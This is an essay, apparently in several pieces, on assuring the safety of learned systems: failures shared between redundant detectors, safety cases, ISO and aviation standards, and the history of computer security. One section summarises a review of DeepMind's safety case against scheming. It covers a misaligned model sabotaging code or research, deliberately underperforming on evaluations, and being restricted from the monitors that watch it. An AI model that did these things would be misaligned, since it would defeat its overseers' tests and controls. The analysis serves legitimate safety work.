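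An imperfect monitor can help, but it has to be very good to help enough. The best classifier in Rozumnyi and colleagues' test caught 35.6 per cent of unfamiliar pictures. If a monitor caught the same share of the network's misses, the braking car would still fail in 1 conflict in 155, only a small improvement on 1 in 100.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Engineers could instead add a second detector and have the car brake if either detector finds a pedestrian. If each fails in 1 conflict in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 conflict in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01), which just meets the limit.

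Now suppose a tenth of each detector's failures come from something that makes both fail, such as a low sun. Those shared failures occur in 0.001 of conflicts. Each detector also fails on its own in 0.009 of conflicts, and both do so by coincidence in 0.009², or 0.000081. Both detectors therefore fail in 0.001081 of conflicts, or about 1 in 900, and shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of these double failures.

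| Share of failures in common | Two detectors all fail | Three detectors all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

Once a tenth of failures are shared, a third detector with the same weakness does almost nothing to help the car detect pedestrians. It does add false alarms, because any one detector can stop the car. Requiring two of the three detectors to agree would cut false alarms, but the car would then miss a pedestrian in about 1 conflict in 3,400, even if the detectors failed independently.

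### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Programmers once hoped to get independence by having separate teams write the same program. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, the programs all ran on the same million random inputs.

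Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

Most of the shared faults were subtle. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, whose ambiguities had already been removed during earlier use. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

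Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. They had concluded only that several versions may still be better than one, but less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages, using models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of drawing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

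Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three, deciding by majority vote, failed 131 times. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times. The worst groups failed 419 times, because two programs that make the same mistake outvote a correct third.

### Shared errors between neural networks

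There is at least as much reason to expect neural networks that learn from similar data to fail together. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran five differently designed object detectors on images from a driving simulator. One detector alone made errors (misses or false detections) on 19.4 per cent of objects. All five were wrong together on 4.4 per cent. If each had been wrong on 19.4 per cent of objects independently, all five would have been wrong together on 0.03 per cent.

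One network with five cameras, mounted up to 60 centimetres either side of the centre, worked less well than five networks with one camera. The single network was wrong from all five views on 9.7 per cent of objects. Two versions of YOLO were both wrong on about 15 per cent, but FCOS and SSD, which differ more in design, were both wrong on only 7 per cent. SSD was the least accurate of the five detectors when used alone, so picking the two most accurate would have missed the best pair. These figures assume a perfect rule for choosing between conflicting answers. With the rules Nagao and Machida actually tried, adding the fifth detector made the results worse.

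Two different kinds of sensor should share fewer failures than two of the same kind. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compared a camera detector with a lidar detector on recordings from real streets. Within 10 metres of the car, the camera detector missed 18.7 per cent of objects and the lidar detector missed 15.6 per cent. Both detectors missed the same 5.2 per cent of objects, compared with the 2.9 per cent expected if their misses were independent. Across all distances, both detectors missed 37.1 per cent of pedestrians. These figures are for single frames and count a box in the wrong place as a miss, so they overstate how often a car would overlook someone altogether. But they rule out estimating the rate of joint failure by multiplying the two detectors' miss rates.

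Cao and colleagues' analysis leaves out weather and lighting, which could increase the overlap. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that software that combines sensor data often assumes the sensors degrade independently. If the calibration between camera and lidar drifts, each sensor can appear to work normally while the two place the same pedestrian in different spots.

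Language models show the same pattern, which matters when one model is used to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that nearly all pairs of models gave the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance, and that more accurate models had more errors in common. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that choosing models from different families barely reduced shared error. Improving each detector may therefore help a redundant pair less than engineers would expect from the individual scores, so they have to measure how often both fail together.

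### The human as fallback

A person is an imperfect backup for a network. The two presumably make different mistakes, but both miss more pedestrians at dusk, and drivers are slow to take over. If a driver who has looked away needs two seconds to look up and brake, a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time, more than its whole stopping distance on a wet road. Some processes are too fast for a person to intervene. *Safe-SDL* describes a technique for making materials that reaches 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, so only the design of the equipment can provide protection.

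The other difficulty is that people stop watching a system closely when it almost never fails, as Uber's operator did in Tempe. *Safe-SDL* warns that giving them too much data makes this worse. People do better when they have time to think. Osprey, one of the laboratory systems the paper discusses, requires a person to approve each plan before any equipment moves.

*Safe-SDL* proposes reducing human supervision once a laboratory has completed enough operations without an incident, typically hundreds. That seems too few. By the rule of three, 300 operations without an incident show only that the incident rate is below about 1 in 100, and the laboratory ran them under the supervision it now wants to remove.

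### The cost of stopping for nothing

The value of a backup depends on how safe a state it leaves the system in. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway signals controlled by two separately written programs. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red and the trains waited. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and a lasting disagreement disconnected the system. That was acceptable because the crew had other procedures for landing safely. A car in traffic has no equally safe state, because an abrupt stop can cause a collision.

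False alarms can cancel a monitor's benefit. The braking car meets a conflict once every 1,000 hours. Suppose its monitor catches all of the network's misses but also stops the car needlessly once every 10 hours, and 1 in 10,000 needless stops injures someone in a rear-end collision. Over 100 conflicts, the monitor prevents one missed pedestrian and causes 10,000 needless stops, which injure one person, though the driver would probably switch it off long before then.

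Some designs try to reduce unnecessary switching. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) lets the learned and verified parts of the perception system work together, instead of having one override the other. Engineers can also make the response gradual. Studies cited in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) found that when and how a car stops after a fault affects the safety of the outcome, and that a car can hand over control in stages as it approaches its limits. The National Academies committee suggests that a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, which may let it recognise the object. Slowing from 50 to 36 km/h cuts the distance the Simplex backup needs to stop on a dry road from 18.2 metres to 10.1. If the alarm was false, the passengers are delayed by a few seconds.

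## Safety cases, standards and levels of rigour

The braking car's engineers now have a hazard log, some proofs, test results and a few monitors, but none of these alone shows that the car is safe enough. They combine them in a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the brakes fail to respond in at most 1 conflict in 100,000". Evidence is material that establishes a fact, such as a test report. An argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim. The argument is the easiest part to leave out. For example, a team might report a network's accuracy per picture without explaining how that relates to missed pedestrians.

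### A safety case for the braking car

Suppose the top claim is that the automatic braking, when switched on, fails in at most 1 conflict in 10,000, or 10 in 100,000. The camera network misses far too many pedestrians to meet that limit alone, so the engineers add a second detector that uses radar. They then divide the limit among four causes of failure:

| Claim | Limit per 100,000 conflicts | Evidence | Main doubt |
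|---|---|---|---|
| The camera network and the radar rarely both miss the pedestrian | 7 | 43,000 conflicts without a joint miss | Similar conflicts may not count as separate trials |
| Mud rarely blocks the lens without the car noticing | 1 | Mud blocks the lens in 10 per 100,000, and a monitor catches nine-tenths of these cases | The monitor may overlook a thin film of salt |
| The car nearly always stops in time once the software has a box | 1 | A proof about a model of the car, and tests of the real brakes on dry and wet asphalt | The model assumes good tyres |
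| The function rarely fails because it stayed on outside its operational domain | 1 | An independent team's tests of the fog monitor | Patchy fog may be hard to detect |

The safety case combines these claims by adding their rates, 7 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 10. This is valid even if the causes tend to occur together, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The case therefore avoids the assumption of independence that makes multiplying failure rates risky.

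It assumes that the four causes are the only ones. This is the weakest step, because the evidence for it is the hazard log, which nobody can show to be complete. A cautious team would reserve part of the limit for causes it has not thought of, and would then need more test conflicts to show that the smaller remaining limit is met.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The first row of the table hides most of the work, because 43,000 good results say little if the team chose the wrong conflicts. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a process for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. They developed it at the University of York. It has six stages, which for the camera network would be roughly as follows:

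1. Scoping: the team takes the safety requirements for the whole car and decides which of them depend on the network.
2. Safety requirements: it turns these into requirements on the network, such as a limit on how often the network misses a pedestrian in five pictures in a row at dusk.
3. Data: it specifies what the pictures must show, then collects separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
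4. Learning: it trains the network and checks it on the internal test set.
5. Verification: it tests the chosen network on the verification set, or proves properties of it.
6. Deployment: it installs the network in the car and tests the car against the original safety requirements.

Each stage after the first ends with its own argument, and the team goes back to earlier stages when a later one exposes a problem. The full process produces 34 items of evidence.

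Developers use the internal test set to choose between versions of the network, which can make the chosen version look better than it is. The verification set must therefore not influence training in any way. Suppose 20 versions each miss 2 per cent of pedestrians, independently. On 1,000 test pedestrians, a typical version misses 20, but the luckiest will miss only about 12. The team would probably pick that version and believe its miss rate was 1.2 per cent, an error that testing on new pictures would correct.

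Borg and colleagues applied all six stages to the network in their simulated braking system, and believe they were the first people outside York to do so comprehensively. The safety case was large even though it covered only one empty road in good weather. They also found that the formula for choosing between trained versions of the network determines important trade-offs, so the whole team has to agree on it. For example, a formula that counts a false alarm as heavily as a missed pedestrian would favour a network that draws too few boxes.

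According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and it always expresses safety requirements as performance and robustness. This suits a pedestrian detector better than a car that takes spoken or written instructions, because an instruction to reverse may be safe in one place and deadly in another. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, offer two reusable arguments for such cars, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. They tried the arguments on a driving system called SimLingo, and their safety case records as context that it runs in a simulator and has a camera as its sensor. Context statements like these show readers where the claim stops applying.

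### How dangerous a function is, and how strictly to check it

Engineers can't give every part of a car the same attention. Standards therefore set a level of rigour, which is the strictness of development and checking, according to the harm a failure could do. In ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- Severity runs from 1 (light or moderate injuries) to 3 (life-threatening or fatal ones).
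- Exposure runs from 1 (a situation most drivers meet less than once a year) to 4 (one that comes up on almost every drive).
- Controllability runs from 1 (at least 99 per cent of the people involved could avoid the harm) to 3 (fewer than 90 per cent could).

The standard has a table for combining the ratings, but adding them gives the same result. A sum of 10 means level D, the strictest; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Ordinary quality management is enough for anything lower.

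In the braking car, a missed pedestrian has severity 3. If a conflict occurs every 1,000 hours and drivers fail to brake in 5 per cent of encounters, someone steps out about every 50 hours. A person who drives an hour a day would meet this about seven times a year, which is exposure 2. Drivers brake in the other 95 per cent of encounters, so controllability is 2. These ratings add up to 7, which is level A. Needless hard braking might have severity 2, exposure 4 (because another vehicle is often close behind) and controllability 3. Those add up to 9, which is level C.

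Braking for nothing gets a stricter level than failing to brake for a person because the driver is supposed to be watching the road. Even with the same network, failing to brake would move up to level B if drivers came to trust the system and braked in only 80 per cent of encounters. It would be level C if the network were used in a driverless taxi that ran 12 hours a day, because someone would step out every four days (exposure 3) and nobody could take over (controllability 3).

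A higher level requires stricter methods, more independent checking and tighter limits on random hardware failures. At level D, the target is fewer than one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours. This target does not limit how often a network overlooks people, because the hardware is working properly when that happens.

Aviation grades software by the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. The standard is DO-178C, which Europe publishes as ED-12C:

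| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No rule |
| E | None | 0 | No rule |

Regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours, but testing can't show that for software. Level A therefore requires a list of good practices rather than a measured failure rate. Airliners' safety record suggests that the practices work in combination, but there is little public evidence of how much each one contributes, so it is hard to decide what a replacement for any of them would have to achieve.

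### Why code coverage says little about a network

Coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Suppose the braking software orders full braking if a box is in the path, the driver is not braking and the car is moving. Under the level A rule, testers must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. They can do this with one test in which all three conditions are true and three more in which a different condition is false each time and the other two are true. If some code never runs in tests derived from the requirements, either a test is missing or the program does something that isn't in the requirements.

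A network's code is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, so one picture of an empty street runs every line of it. That picture also exercises both branches of max(0, z), because some units receive positive numbers and others negative ones. A tester could therefore satisfy the coverage rules for the code without ever showing the network a pedestrian. The parameters determine the behaviour that matters, and nobody can trace a parameter to a requirement.

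Researchers have tried counting units instead of lines of code. Borg and colleagues mention DeepXplore, a tool that tries to increase neuron coverage, the share of units that the tests have activated, while looking for inputs on which similar networks disagree. But full neuron coverage can also be easy to reach. In the small network with h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), the single input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 activates both hidden units. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that the tests are broad enough, though low coverage may show that they are too narrow.

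### What the newer standards require

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it gives little guidance on a network that works as designed but fails to detect people in dark coats. ISO 21448 covers such cases. As Borg and colleagues summarise the process, engineers test the function in known hazardous scenarios, search for others, and estimate how likely the remaining unknown ones are. If the risk is still too high, they change the function. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks, and each company decides how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

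ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is more specific to AI in road vehicles. It describes how to derive safety requirements, check that data are good and complete enough, design the system to contain failures, and assemble the evidence for an assurance argument. The aim is to support a claim that there is no unreasonable risk. It concentrates on machine learning, but ISO notes that it does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. Most carmakers would want to use it for deep neural networks.

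UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and contains long lists of topics the case must cover, from sensor faults to vandalism. It sets no general limit on acceptable risk, so two companies could follow it and accept different levels of risk.

Other documents apply across industries. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. As a technical report, it offers guidance without binding requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements for the same three uses and complement existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project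 listing.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) grades aviation AI by its authority as well as by the harm it could do. Level 1 AI assists people, Level 2 AI acts under human oversight, and Level 3 AI may act with little or no human intervention. EASA's proposed rules would require organisations to define the operational domain, show that their data represent it, keep training and test data independent, and monitor the system in service. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would initially limit how critical an AI function may be, and that systems may not keep learning in operation. Retraining would happen on the ground, through a controlled change process.

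The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose decision-making nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. Taken literally, this would exclude nearly every large neural network, however well it performed. EASA's demand that the explanation suit the situation in which someone relies on it seems more workable. EASA also sensibly accepts that a tool may not need approval if someone independently checks all of its output. An AI that writes proofs for a small, trusted checker could benefit from that rule.

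EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing a joint process standard for learned components, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) presents it as the first international standard to establish industrial best practices for such products. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but the work is behind schedule, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists a draft. A report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

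EASA's rules are also unfinished. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the agency extended its guidance to Level 3 systems, including operations in which the human is remote or absent. But the proposed rules are separate from this guidance and so far cover only systems that assist people or work with them.

| Document | Position in early December 2026 |
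|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Full standard since 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Provisional specification since December 2024; ISO registered a proposal in March 2026 for part of a full standard |
| UL 4600 | In use since 2020; third edition 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance since January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In preparation; comments on the draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC |
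| EASA's AI rules | Proposed in November 2025; comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported in September that EASA had yet to respond; a second proposal will apply the rules to each area of aviation |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft; EUROCAE aims to publish by 31 December 2026 |

The EU's AI Act will add legal duties for high-risk systems. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, The National Law Review reported that month.

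### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger. The people preparing it had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for about 30 years. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified.

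Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and call them "risk cases". Nancy Leveson went further in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), arguing that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. On this view, the Nimrod team's failure was a natural result of the task. Leveson would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

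Supporters of safety cases have three main replies. One is to write the doubts into the case. In Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, the case's writers list every reason they can find why a claim might be false. Each such reason is called a defeater. The writers must then answer each defeater or assess the remaining risk and accept it openly. The last column of the braking car's table is a start on this. Listing doubts makes them harder to forget, but the writers still choose which doubts to list and when an answer is good enough.

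Independent review deals with that weakness better, provided the reviewers check the safety case properly. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had approved it without doing so.

The remaining reply is to measure confidence. Suppose the braking team is 95 per cent confident in each of its four numerical claims. The chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 4 × 5 = 20 per cent, so the team can be only 80 per cent confident in all four. To reach 95 per cent overall, it needs 98.75 per cent for each claim, which raises the required number of conflicts without a joint miss from 43,000 to about 63,000. This correction is useful, but nobody can calculate a similar figure for the claim that the hazard log is complete.

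### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried all three replies on a frontier AI model. Google DeepMind had published a safety case for its large language model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm when used inside the company, even if it was misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause such harm only if it had both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most capable humans. It used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

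Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They found that it lacked four things that engineers in other industries would expect:

| Missing | What DeepMind had published | Difficulty for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| System definition | A claim about a model in "internal deployment" | The claim might cover the model alone or also its tools and memory, and its users might be DeepMind's staff or all of Google's 185,000 or so employees |
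| Hazard log | Descriptions of three threats: sabotage of code, of research and of decisions | The threats have no structured ratings of severity or likelihood, and there is no argument that the list is complete |
| Criticality class | Nothing | Nobody can tell how strong the evidence has to be |
| Validity limits | A statement that the case covers immediate successors within four months | No measurable change in the model or its use would end the case sooner |

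The last gap matters because the case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are trying to improve some of them because a model that understands its situation and plans well is a better product. DeepMind also left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They then applied the three factors from ISO 26262 and judged the case to be highly critical, because severity was high by definition, exposure could be high if all of Google used the model, and controllability was uncertain.

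Barrett and colleagues also disputed DeepMind's argument that, because people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. They cite two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike example is a good one, but the Knight Capital loss is less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm.

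The reviewers concluded that the test results moderately support the narrow claim that the model did badly at the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out that the model did badly on purpose. The reviewers tried to weigh the evidence more formally by comparing how likely each result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. They found that this helped their own thinking, but that the output was not directly useful because the estimates were subjective and the tests overlapped. Measured confidence was therefore the least useful of the three replies.

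The review has limits. The reviewers saw only what DeepMind had published, so the lack of a hazard log in the paper does not prove that the company had none. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release. One of them, Bloomfield, helped create the method they were testing. Many of their doubts came up in the first week of reading, before the structured analysis began, so much of the benefit may have come from knowledgeable outsiders reading the case, not from the method.

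### Should frontier AI developers meet these norms?

Lee and colleagues argue that the traditional safety case depends on conditions that frontier AI does not meet. Engineers could specify an aircraft's controls in advance and freeze the design after approval, but developers of a large model discover what it can do only after training it, often have no agreed right answers to test it against, and keep changing it. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not know when the model has changed.

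These are good reasons to expect a weaker safety case, but not to leave out its basic parts. A developer can state which tools a model has, who may use it, what could go wrong and which changes would require a new assessment, all without understanding the network's parameters. If anything, validity limits need to be clearer for a system that changes often. Barrett and colleagues say that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field more than a fault particular to DeepMind, and they praise the company for publishing a case that others could criticise. They also acknowledge that such criticism could discourage developers from publishing. That risk is an argument for requiring safety cases from every developer, because under a voluntary system the most open company gets the most criticism.

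Slow review is a more practical obstacle. The review took three months, and DeepMind's case was meant to cover successors for only four months. Reviewers could work faster with full access from the start. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have sent the case back early for the missing documents. Developers could also give trusted reviewers access to confidential evidence without publishing it.

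Levels of rigour are harder to transfer. An aviation engineer with level A software can look up 71 objectives, but a frontier developer who accepted that its model was highly critical would find no equivalent list that anyone has shown to be adequate. Barrett and colleagues argue that highly critical uses of a system nobody can inspect require evidence about the developer's processes and organisation as well as behavioural tests. This seems right, but good processes do not show what a particular model will do either.

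Developers could apply EASA's proposed limit on criticality before such a list exists. Under this limit, if the evidence for a learned component is too weak for a critical function, the component is given a less critical one. For a frontier model used inside a company, that could mean letting it write code but not release it, or denying it access to the systems that monitor it. The developer would then have to show that these restrictions hold, which is a narrower claim than saying the model could not cause severe harm. The restrictions would also make the model less useful, so developers have a commercial reason to relax them before the evidence improves.

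## What happened in computer security, from 1967 to 2026

In the 1960s, the US military faced the same choice between restricting a system and using it fully. Until then, operators had usually kept a computer in a locked room and run one job at a time. Time-sharing computers instead served many people at once through terminals, so different people's programs were in memory together. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, describes learning to program on such a machine in California in 1965. A few trainees got tired of waiting for space and wrote a program that moved other users' work aside. It sometimes crashed the whole system, which the staff attributed to college kids having fun.

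The armed forces had more to lose, because they wanted people with different security clearances to share a machine. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command mostly carried unclassified cargo and passengers, but it occasionally flew secret missions with the same aircraft and crews. Lipner recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that the command wanted one computer for both, open to users with no clearance. Without such a machine, the Air Force had to buy separate computers, clear everybody to the highest level, or do its secret work at night with the terminals disconnected. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) put the extra cost at about $100 million a year.

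### The Ware and Anderson reports

Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation raised the problem at a conference in April 1967, in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967). He pointed to weaknesses in people, hardware, software and communications, and asked whether a foreign intelligence service might target a computer network. That autumn, the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, set up a task force under Ware. Its findings, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Defense Science Board, 1970), became known as the Ware Report.

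The Defense Science Board task force concluded that engineers could secure a shared computer if every user had a clearance and worked at a guarded terminal on a protected line, but not if the computer also served people without clearances on ordinary lines. Two of its reasons were that large programs changed often and that it was virtually impossible to verify that they had no errors.

In a covering memo, Ware asked the Defense Department to influence designers to install security controls "before the fact". But the government kept the report classified until 1975, so few commercial designers could read it. In *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls*, Ware (1970) also asked for safeguards for personal files before data banks "proliferate widely and without control".

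Two years later, an Air Force panel drew on the work of tiger teams, specialists who try to break into a system with the owner's permission. Anderson (1972), who compiled the panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, noted that no known tiger team had ever failed. From the informal accounts of security staff, he judged that the systems disclosed secrets by accident less often than people handling paper documents did. The teams still broke in because the designers had planned for mistakes but not for deliberate attacks.

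### Penetrate and patch

The obvious response, called penetrate and patch, was to repair each flaw that testers found by breaking in. The panel considered this "futile for achieving multilevel security", meaning security on a machine shared by people with different clearances. A manufacturer and its customer had recently tried it on one large system. They spent 10 to 15 person-years making more than 250 changes, and testers then broke in again with less than one person-week of work.

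Anderson compared the options by what they would cost each side:

| Treatment of the system | Cost to the defender | Cost to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrite selected parts | $1.5 to 2.5 million | $100,000 to $250,000 |
| Redesign and rewrite everything | $10 million | Attack blocked |

By these estimates, a defender who patched spent $100 for every dollar added to the attacker's costs. Rewriting selected parts cut this to about $12. The last row was a prediction, since nobody had built such a system.

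Schaefer, whose employer sold break-in tests, found that repaired systems were generally easier to penetrate the next time, because the patches introduced new flaws. Tiger teams learned to attack the patches first. The tests were also supposed to persuade customers to pay for a proper redesign, but no single customer could afford one, and some customers decided that nobody would attempt such an obscure attack.

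The tiger teams were not neutral. Schaefer acknowledges that researchers used break-ins to create demand for security research. One successful break-in is still enough to show that a system has a flaw, though this bias would matter a great deal if the teams had been estimating how often systems fail. Anderson pointed out that when a tiger team fails to get in, the security of the system is unknown.

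### The reference monitor

The panel's alternative was to put all the checking in one place. Whenever a program tries to read a file, change it or run another program, a mechanism called a reference monitor looks up whether the user behind the program has permission. It has to meet three requirements:

- It checks every access, without exception.
- No other program can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

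This approach is appealing because the rest of the operating system no longer has to be correct. Researchers used to say that an enemy could write all of that remaining code and the secrets would still be safe.

Existing systems fell well short of this. GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers, confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended the check while acting on the user's behalf, so it did not check every access. If the whole operating system counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

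The panel was clear that something other than the reference monitor has to establish who the user is, protect the communication lines and stop people from stealing the tapes. The third requirement needed correcting, because small programs are not always simple. Schaefer describes companies that limited the length of each module and ended up with modules that stopped in the middle of a task and called another to finish it. A later standard called for a simple organisation instead of a small size.

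### Multics and Project Guardian

The most promising system to build on was Multics, whose designers at MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs had made security a main goal from 1965. Karger and Schell tried to break into it for the Air Force in the early 1970s. In *Thirty Years Later*, they still consider it more secure than most commercial systems on sale in 2002. They credit its programming language and hardware for the near absence of buffer overflows, a very common flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data.

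They still broke in. They also planted a harmless version of a hidden entrance in Honeywell's development copy, and the company unknowingly delivered it to the Pentagon. Nobody noticed it until about a year after they published a report that hinted at it. Designing for security from the start had made the system much better, but it still couldn't keep out a professional.

Karger and Schell had concluded that Multics needed rebuilding around a security kernel, the software part of a reference monitor. Honeywell, MIT, the Air Force and the research organisation MITRE began this work as Project Guardian, but the Air Force ended it in 1976, early in the design phase. Karger and Schell maintain that the project was going well, cost little and had wide support among users. Lipner says that Air Force headquarters never fully supported the funding, because some senior executives believed that industry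 would solve any problem worth solving. All three worked on the Air Force's programme, so none is disinterested, but they agree that the project ended for reasons other than technical failure.

### The Orange Book

The Defense Department then changed its approach. Instead of paying for secure systems, it would test commercial ones and publish the results, hoping that customers would ask for the better grades. The criteria came out in August 1983 in a bright orange cover and became known as the Orange Book. Above class D, for products that failed, it had six classes:

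| Class | Main addition | Candidate named in the 1982 draft |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control who sees their files | Unix |
| C2 | The system records what each person does | Security add-ons for IBM's MVS |
| B1 | Files carry security labels that users cannot override | A modified version of GCOS |
| B2 | Labels cover everything, and the design has a clear structure | Multics as sold |
| B3 | A full reference monitor | Multics as Project Guardian would have rebuilt it |
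| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design | Four experimental or military systems |

A1 required verification of the design, but not of the program written from it. The draft had included a higher class, A2, for verified programs. Schaefer, who was chief scientist of the government's evaluation centre, explains that the final version left A2 out because nobody could yet verify the program of a practical system.

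Manufacturers were expected to start at C2 and move up to higher classes, but few did. Lipner's figures add up to 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, 15 of them at B2 or above, including four at A1. Some of these evaluations were of new versions of products that had already been evaluated. By the late 1980s, the government had adopted the slogan "C2 by '92", which made the second-lowest class its goal.

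### Why manufacturers and customers gave up on it

Evaluation was slow and costly, partly because nobody agreed on what the criteria meant. An online forum where evaluators and manufacturers discussed them collected more than 2,500 entries. One evaluator defined "security relevant" as anything the evaluators felt might be relevant. Evaluators also demanded extensive design documents even for the lower evaluation classes, so manufacturers hired people to write documents that their own developers didn't use.

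The market was too small to justify this effort. Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security product in 1990 for lack of customers, and IBM gave away a B2 version of its Xenix operating system. Commercial buyers did not want compulsory security labels, and even the government bought few of the products it had asked for.

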